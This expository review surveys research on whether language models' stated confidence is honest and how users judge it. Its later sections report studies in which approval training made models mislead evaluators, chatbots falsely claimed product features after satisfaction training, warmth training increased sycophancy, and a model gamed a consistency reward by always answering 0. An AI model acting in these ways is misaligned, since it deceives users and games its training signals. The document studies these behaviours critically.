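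| Users | Below 0.75 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the expected calibration error. It is 0.10 for the model and 0.43 for users, so the calibration gap is 0.33.

To measure the discrimination gap, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The model is more confident in the right answer in 22 pairs, or 0.92. Users are more confident in the right answer in only 6 pairs, or 0.25, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.67.

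Both gaps are needed because a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to believe. For example, a model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.60 would have no calibration error. Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers. Splitting the model's lower group at 0.5 would raise the calibration error from 0.10 to 0.14, so a real study needs far more than ten questions.

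The term "calibration gap" can also be misleading. Steyvers and colleagues describe it as the difference between users' confidence and the model's, which averages zero in this example, but they calculate the difference between two calibration errors. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the same term means a model's average stated confidence minus its accuracy, which doesn't involve users.

### How far users were from the models

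Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with the model's ordinary explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the second, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The right-hand column of the table below comes from the second experiment and includes only ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

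| Model | Measure | Model | Users, ordinary wording | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

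With ordinary wording, users did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. Despite this small gap, users and GPT-4o mini disagreed, because the model mostly underrated its answers while users often overrated them.

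The calibration results may exaggerate how much people overrate models in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions spread across the models' confidence levels, so the set was unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who knew roughly how often chatbots get trivia right would have looked overconfident here. The discrimination gap doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how users rank the answers and not on how many are right.

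Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Confidence rose with each step in length, but discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions. A developer could therefore raise users' trust just by making explanations longer.

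Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps for all three models, except that users' calibration error for GPT-4o mini fell below the model's own. But participants saw wording unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so nobody in the study used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" ones when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" ones when it was higher.

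They chose these thresholds to get the best results from the same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger. The improvement doesn't seem to depend entirely on that choice, since GPT-3.5's averages over all the thresholds they tried were still better than with ordinary wording (0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for discrimination). A harder problem is that asking a model to sound unsure can change the content of its explanation. One of GPT-3.5's "not sure" explanations started with doubts about answer A but ended with the statement that the correct answer was D. Some of the drop in users' confidence may come from contradictions like this.

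Matched wording helped people judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments, where they answered after seeing the model's answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing when to doubt a model is most useful to people who can look the answer up, and these participants had to rely on what they knew.

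Experience with a model doesn't reliably close the gap. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they weren't confident in their own answer. The rate fell to 21% only among people who were very confident and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

### Whether users ever see the inconsistency

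Users can take a model's inconsistency into account only if they know about it, and most of them see one answer to each question. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) examined how much inconsistency these users miss. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 versions of one prompt with small changes such as "day" for "date". Their consistency score was the chance that two answers picked at random from the 32 matched, much like the agreement scores described earlier.

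GPT-4 did best, with an average consistency of 70.5%. It gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time for people for whom it gave the same date in all 32 answers. Consistency was much less useful as a sign of accuracy with Falcon-7B, a weaker model, which gave perfectly consistent answers for 20 people and was right about one. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

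Jacomy and Borra repeatedly asked ChatGPT when the singer Jon Micah Sumrall was born and got dates from 1977 to 1980, each stated as fact. An ordinary user would have had trouble noticing the inconsistency, because Jacomy and Borra had to open a new chat each time they asked. A user who asks again in the same conversation will probably get the first answer back, and may trust it more for no good reason.

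Jacomy and Borra use this to explain why people credit chatbots with knowledge. A chatbot makes statements, acknowledges what it said earlier, talks about itself, sounds confident and is often right. In a person, these would be good signs of beliefs with reasons behind them, so users are being fairly reasonable given what they have seen. Jacomy and Borra doubt that telling students that models can't know anything will change their minds, because it contradicts what the students have experienced. They suggest having students produce the conflicting answers themselves, but don't measure whether this changes anyone's trust.

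They also argue that models have no reliable knowledge of what they know, because a model's reports about itself are as inconsistent as its other outputs. That goes too far, since in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues the models' probabilities favoured the right answer in about three-quarters of pairs. The models had useful information about their own reliability, but little of it reached users through the ordinary explanations.

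### Showing users several answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users can see the inconsistency. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which the study counted as correct, or Germany.

People rated the AI's ability lower when the passages disagreed, by about 0.16 standard deviations. They also did slightly better on questions about what they had read, although this effect was clear only for people who saw two passages. Many of those who saw three seem to have accepted the majority answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that showing two answers can discourage people from relying too much on a model and encourage critical reading.

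The figures on who changed their minds suggest something less helpful. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer in most of their passages.

| Passages shown | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| All in agreement, or only one | 18 of 19 (95%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Two against one | 11 of 16 (69%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

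Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so they trusted it less overall without getting better at telling when it was wrong. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so other topics might give a different result. The study also examined views of the AI's ability, not its sincerity. Some participants thought the AI had become confused, which is a judgment about its competence.

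In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people, nearly all graduate students, saw both single GPT-4 answers and sets of ten answers to the same question. Seeing ten answers had no statistically significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

The interviews show why the average might not change. One participant saw ten conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers about the inventor of the lightbulb showed how much the model knew, whether or not all the facts were true. A third found variation more human. Agreement was also persuasive. One participant said they wouldn't even check Google if the main answer never changed, but Falcon-7B's birth dates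 show how risky it is to skip that check.

Users can also come across inconsistency within a single reply. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contained statements that could not all be true. The researchers had identified such contradictions as a likely influence on trust after watching people use ChatGPT. A reply that contradicts itself is easy to doubt, but a model that is uncertain whether the answer is Amundsen or Scott can write a coherent paragraph about either.

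### Faithful uncertainty

A model could instead tell users how likely it is to give a different answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. For a reply that makes n claims, the score is

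Faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |d − c|

where d is a claim's decisiveness, or the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, and c is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict it. Suppose a model names Amundsen six times in ten and Scott the other four. If it replies "It was Amundsen" and readers take that as 95% certain, the score is 1 − |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.65. If it replies "I think it was Amundsen, but I'm not certain" and readers take that as 60%, the score is 1.

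The formula links the two kinds of measurement, because c comes from the model's consistency and d from how people understand its words. Researchers usually have a language model estimate d, which is a weak point because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret probability words as higher probabilities than people do. If researchers asked users for d, much as Steyvers and colleagues did, the formula would actually compare a model with its users.

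A model can avoid errors by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, but it then withholds many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with fairly typical discrimination had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. They see faithful uncertainty as a way to avoid this trade-off, because a model that expresses doubt can give the answers it is unsure of as possibilities for the user to check.

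Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the measure that weights every level of confidence equally, and that a score of 0.5 means a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. The second claim holds only for a model that always sounds completely certain or always sounds completely doubtful. A model that sounded 50% confident in every answer would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than the leading models. Yet Yona and colleagues themselves say that such uniform hedging is uninformative, so a tester should also report whether the model sounds more doubtful about the answers it gives less consistently.

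*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) tries to improve faithfulness by training models on suitably hedged replies, and *MetaFaith* (2025) tries to improve it by prompting. Yona and colleagues argue that the goal is achievable in principle, because it requires a model to report its own state but doesn't require it to know the truth. The difficulty is choosing which part of that state to report. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tied a very small model's expressions of doubt first to the probability of the words in its answer, and then to agreement among repeated answers. Word probability ranked right answers above wrong ones 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and agreement did so 66% of the time. The comparison covered one model and 60 facts, and Cochinescu made it after seeing that the original test had failed, but it favours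 consistency among answers as the basis for expressing doubt.

### What faithful uncertainty would not fix

A model that is consistently wrong would still sound certain. When GPT-4 gave the same birth date 32 times, that date was wrong in about 9% of cases, and a faithful version of the model would state even the wrong dates without doubt. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

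The faithfulness score also wouldn't detect a lie told on instruction. If the shop's chatbot denies the kettle's fault in every repeated answer, its measured confidence in the denial is 1. A flat denial matches that confidence, so the score is close to perfect. To detect the lie, the tester would have to sample the repeated answers without the shop's instructions, as in MASK.

Users may also misread the doubt a model expresses. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that the phrases GPT-4o uses don't always follow their usual order of strength. On a set of science questions, the average probability behind "I think" was 0.71, while for "I'm confident" it was 0.65. A user could reasonably, but wrongly, give the second phrase more weight. Percentages would avoid this problem, though the people Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what percentages meant.

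A model that expresses doubt could lose users' trust even when they understand the doubt. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers, and reply that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work and that in a long reply the model can flag just the doubtful date or line of code. This doesn't answer the objection for short factual questions, where the doubt applies to the whole answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

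A better test would compare people whose chatbot expresses more doubt when its answers are less consistent with people whose chatbot expresses doubt just as often but at random. Participants should be free to look things up, since the main benefit would be knowing when to check. If the first group checked more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones than the second, the warnings would be giving them useful information. The tester should also ask both groups whether the chatbot seemed sincere, because people could make good use of the warnings and still think the chatbot was being evasive.

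## What training for one kind of honesty does to the other

A developer can train a model to score well on either measurement by rewarding answers that people approve of or answers that stay the same when the question is reworded. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score, including habits that have nothing to do with honesty. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

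### Training on human approval

The most popular way to turn a text predictor into a chatbot that people like is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People judge a sample of answers, either by rating each one or by choosing the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
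3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Only the reward model's prediction affects training. If raters tend to approve of confident or wordy answers, the reward model will probably learn to give those answers high scores, and the language model will learn to write them.

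Suppose raters approve of 90% of confident right answers, 60% of confident wrong answers and 30% of replies that admit ignorance. A model with a 40% chance of being right gets approval 72% of the time if it answers confidently (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6), but only 30% if it says it doesn't know. Even a model that is certain to be wrong would get approval 60% of the time by answering confidently. Training on these ratings would make the model seem more knowledgeable but admit ignorance less often.

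### Whether it makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs and earned a reward if the programs passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

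| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. Their arguments also became more consistent. Before training, a model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistake. After being trained for approval, it more often made a coherent case for the wrong answer, so users lost a visible sign that it was wrong.

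This evidence was influential in 2024 but is weaker now. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems in the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text.

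Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on general preferences with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

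According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limited information is realistic, since human judges often don't see everything either. That fairly describes a customer asking about a product she can't inspect, but the 2024 paper didn't mention that the model and its judge were missing the passage. The re-examination covered only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, in which people who did have the passage accepted more wrong answers. That finding still holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained, but it is doubtful that ordinary approval training has such a large effect.

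It is also unclear whether those models were dishonest. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that was almost perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model, possibly because that model was mistaken and had no hidden belief for the probe to find.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured whether a model's claims still depend on its beliefs after training on approval. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index, published in July 2025, is

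BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief in each statement, as a probability from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

Suppose customers ask the shop's chatbot whether a kettle has each of six features. The table shows the chatbot's beliefs and what three versions of it might say.

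| Feature | Belief that the kettle has it | Before training | After training | A consistent liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holds 1.7 litres | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifts off its base | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a limescale filter | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps water warm | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boils quietly | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| Correlation (r) | | 0.96 | 0.58 | −0.96 |
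| Bullshit Index | | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

In a simulated online shop, Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

The models' claims are stronger evidence than the index because the researchers controlled what the models were told and didn't have to estimate what they believed. In some scenarios, the researchers told the chatbot in its instructions that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted. Llama-3-8b said that the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the instructions didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

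Some replies were misleading without being false. One customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED display. Before training, Llama-2-7b replied that the information didn't give the panel type for two of them and that the third wasn't OLED. After training, it said the two with unspecified panels could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

One weakness of the index is that it gives the liar in the kettle example the same score as the honest chatbot, because the formula drops the sign of the correlation. Liang and colleagues recommend checking the sign separately, so a report should always give r alongside the index.

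A model with a low standard for making claims can also score as indifferent to the truth on the index. After training, the chatbot in the example says yes to every feature it thinks has at least a 20% chance of being there. It exaggerates, but it isn't indifferent, because its claims depend entirely on its beliefs.

The index also doesn't work if a model always makes the same claim, because there is then no correlation to calculate. In a further test, GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, but every scenario had bad news to disclose, so a perfectly honest model would have disclosed it every time and had no score. Liang and colleagues warn that scores so close to the maximum may hide the effects of different prompts. The printed correlations also don't match the scores, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. GPT-4o-mini's is given as −0.48, which would make its index 0.52, and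 the others are also ten times too large.

The estimate of belief comes from the probability of the first word or symbol in a multiple-choice answer, and training could change how a model answers such questions without changing what it believes. The result is reasonable evidence that training for satisfaction can make small models' claims match their beliefs less closely, but it doesn't show how much this happens in current models.

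### Training for warmth

A developer may also train a model to be friendlier without intending to change what it says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) tests whether its answers change anyway. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models on the rewritten replies.

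The researchers gave the original and warm versions up to 500 questions from each of four sets. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

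The increase was larger when the user seemed vulnerable or had already stated a wrong answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise for each of the four question sets is below that range, so 7.4 points is a safer figure to cite.

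Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused the effect. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Four of the five models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

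However, the training may have taught more than a friendly tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the rewriting instructions, which included reassuring users and validating their feelings. A model trained on these replies could easily learn to validate users' opinions too. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so some of the others may have lost a correction or a caveat. Training a model to be friendly without validating users might do less harm.

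The study measured accuracy and agreement with false beliefs, not honesty. To test whether a warm model was being dishonest, a tester would have to compare its reply to a sad user with its answer to the same question asked neutrally. The larger effect when users were sad suggests some dishonesty, because a user's mood is not evidence about medicine. The extra errors on plain questions are harder to explain as dishonesty.

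Even so, the combined effect on users could be large. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and users accept half of its wrong answers, so that 10 answers in 100 mislead someone. If warmth raises the error rate to 27.4% and raises acceptance of wrong answers to 67%, the rate in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about 18 answers in 100 mislead someone. The two numbers come from different studies and may not combine this simply, but both effects increase the number of misleading answers that users accept.

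### Training a model to resist the user

Consistency training has the opposite aim. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a plain question. They then add a distraction, such as a user who says they prefer a wrong option, and train the model to give the same answer as before. A second method makes the model's internal activity, rather than its words, similar in the two cases.

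The tests covered five Google models, up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither clearly reduced the models' general knowledge. The smallest model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% of the time after training with the second method.

The drawbacks were clearer when Irpan and colleagues used the same approach against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. On one test, training that matched the model's words cut the attacks' success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model then answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after training on internal activity. They acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. With sycophancy, it might ignore a user's evidence along with the user's opinion.

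This training comes close to the definition of honesty used here, because it teaches a model to say under pressure what it says when asked neutrally. It also preserves the model's mistakes, so it can make the model more honest without making it more truthful. In the sycophancy experiments, the target was the recorded answer, whether right or wrong. A model that believes Scott reached the South Pole first would learn to keep saying so, even to a user who correctly objects.

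The method also assumes that the model behaves well on plain questions. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases in which it did. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Africa and Mani which found that consistency training can reinforce bad behaviour already present in a model. Success against one kind of pressure also doesn't guarantee success against another. In the paper's own experiments, matching other parts of a model's internal activity reduced sycophancy further, but every method of that kind made the model more likely to produce distressed replies after repeated rejection. Matching the words nearly eliminated that tendency.

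### Training a model to agree with itself

Some methods reward agreement directly, without first recording a target answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a system that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question. Without being given the right answers, the system became more accurate on one set of trivia questions and stayed within two points of its earlier accuracy on another. The paper attributes this to a model being able to reproduce a right answer across wordings more easily than an invented one. It also notes that the method can produce consistent but wrong answers.

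Training a model to answer consistently can raise its accuracy while making it always wrong on some questions. Suppose a model answers ten questions many times each. On seven of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 61%. Now suppose training rewards the most common answer to each question until the model gives no other. Accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now gets the last three questions wrong every time.

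*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the majority pushes the model's most likely answer towards certainty, whether or not it is correct. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), correct answers can disappear from a model's samples early in training. The paper also proves that rewards that keep a model's answers varied, if they treat all answers alike, can preserve a correct answer in the minority but can't make it the majority.

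Agreement can also rise with no lasting benefit. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a Qwen model was trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems. Its answers became more and more consistent, but its accuracy didn't improve to match. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that such training can help at first and then collapse.

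The most extreme case comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). After long training that rewarded agreement with the majority of its own attempts, a small Qwen model gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It earned the full reward because every attempt gave the same final answer.

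That model would get a perfect score for consistency, though its reasoning contradicts its answer. This is a problem for the working definition of belief used here, because stability is much weaker evidence of belief once a developer has trained a model to give stable answers. Testers then need other evidence, such as the model's reasoning or its answers to questions about related facts.

The training also removes a useful sign of error. In the ten-question example, the model originally agreed with itself less often on the questions it tended to get wrong. After training, it gives the same answer every time to each of the ten questions, so testers and users can't tell which answers to doubt by asking again. Self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling does not detect, become more common.

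It makes sense to use consistency training mainly on questions whose answers the developer can check, and to report how often the model stops giving right answers as well as how often its answers agree. Faghih and colleagues instead have the model paraphrase the question when it answers, which needs no training and recovers some of the knowledge that a single wording misses.

None of these studies surveyed users about whether the trained models seemed more sincere. People tend to trust a model more when it takes their side, so training a model to resist pressure could make it more honest but less credible.

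### Scoring honesty against the model's own probabilities

In the June 2026 position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should stop using approval as the standard for honesty. They say people want honest AI but reward something else when they rate particular answers. By their definition, an honest system doesn't seek approval by giving outputs that are false or misleading according to its own probabilities, strategically leaving things out, or distorting its confidence.

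One proposed audit compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities as a tester reframes the question. Suppose a model gives the answer "Amundsen" a probability of 0.6. It words its answer as fairly unsure for a neutral user, but as certain for a user who already favours Amundsen. If the internal probability is still 0.6 in the second conversation, the audit would flag the reply, because the model's stated confidence matched the user's opinion rather than its own probability.

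Kazeev and Phan also want honesty to be a constraint, a limit that a model may not cross however much it would gain. If honesty were only one goal among several, a model rewarded for good outcomes could learn to tell beneficial lies, such as exaggerating how well a treatment works because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. Training for approval can also lead to deception, and a constraint would rule out both kinds of deception. A model could still write a persuasive sales pitch, but it couldn't invent a customer's testimonial.

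The proposal has the right target, but Kazeev and Phan don't test the audit, and it would be hard to carry out. Word probabilities are not the same as beliefs, and they were a poor guide to right answers in Cochinescu's small experiment. Probabilities also can't show that a model has left out an important fact. If developers trained models to pass the audit, Goodhart's law would apply again, because a model could pass by changing its internal probabilities to match what it says. Developers should therefore keep at least some of the audit's questions out of training.

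### Why users' judgments still matter

An honest model can't inform users who don't believe it, and Wen and colleagues' paper contains some evidence that this is a practical problem. In an additional experiment, they rewarded models only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training had not improved the models' explanations, and people often said they were unsure.

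Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, but users believe only 40% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, users believe 36 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. A more persuasive model is right 70% of the time and users believe 80% of its answers, so they believe 56 correct ones and 24 wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false belief does. For questions about medicine doses, the first is probably safer, but users still don't believe 54 of its 90 correct answers.

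Kazeev and Phan partly accept this point when they say that users will abandon an assistant that lectures them for one that doesn't. But that doesn't mean developers should train for belief in general. If users of the first model believed 80% of its right answers and still only 40% of its wrong ones, it would inform them 72 times and mislead them 4 times. Users' judgments are therefore worth measuring, and developers should try to increase the difference between how often users believe right answers and how often they believe wrong ones. Rewarding correctness may sometimes help with that too, since on the programming task it made Wen and colleagues' evaluators more confident and better calibrated.
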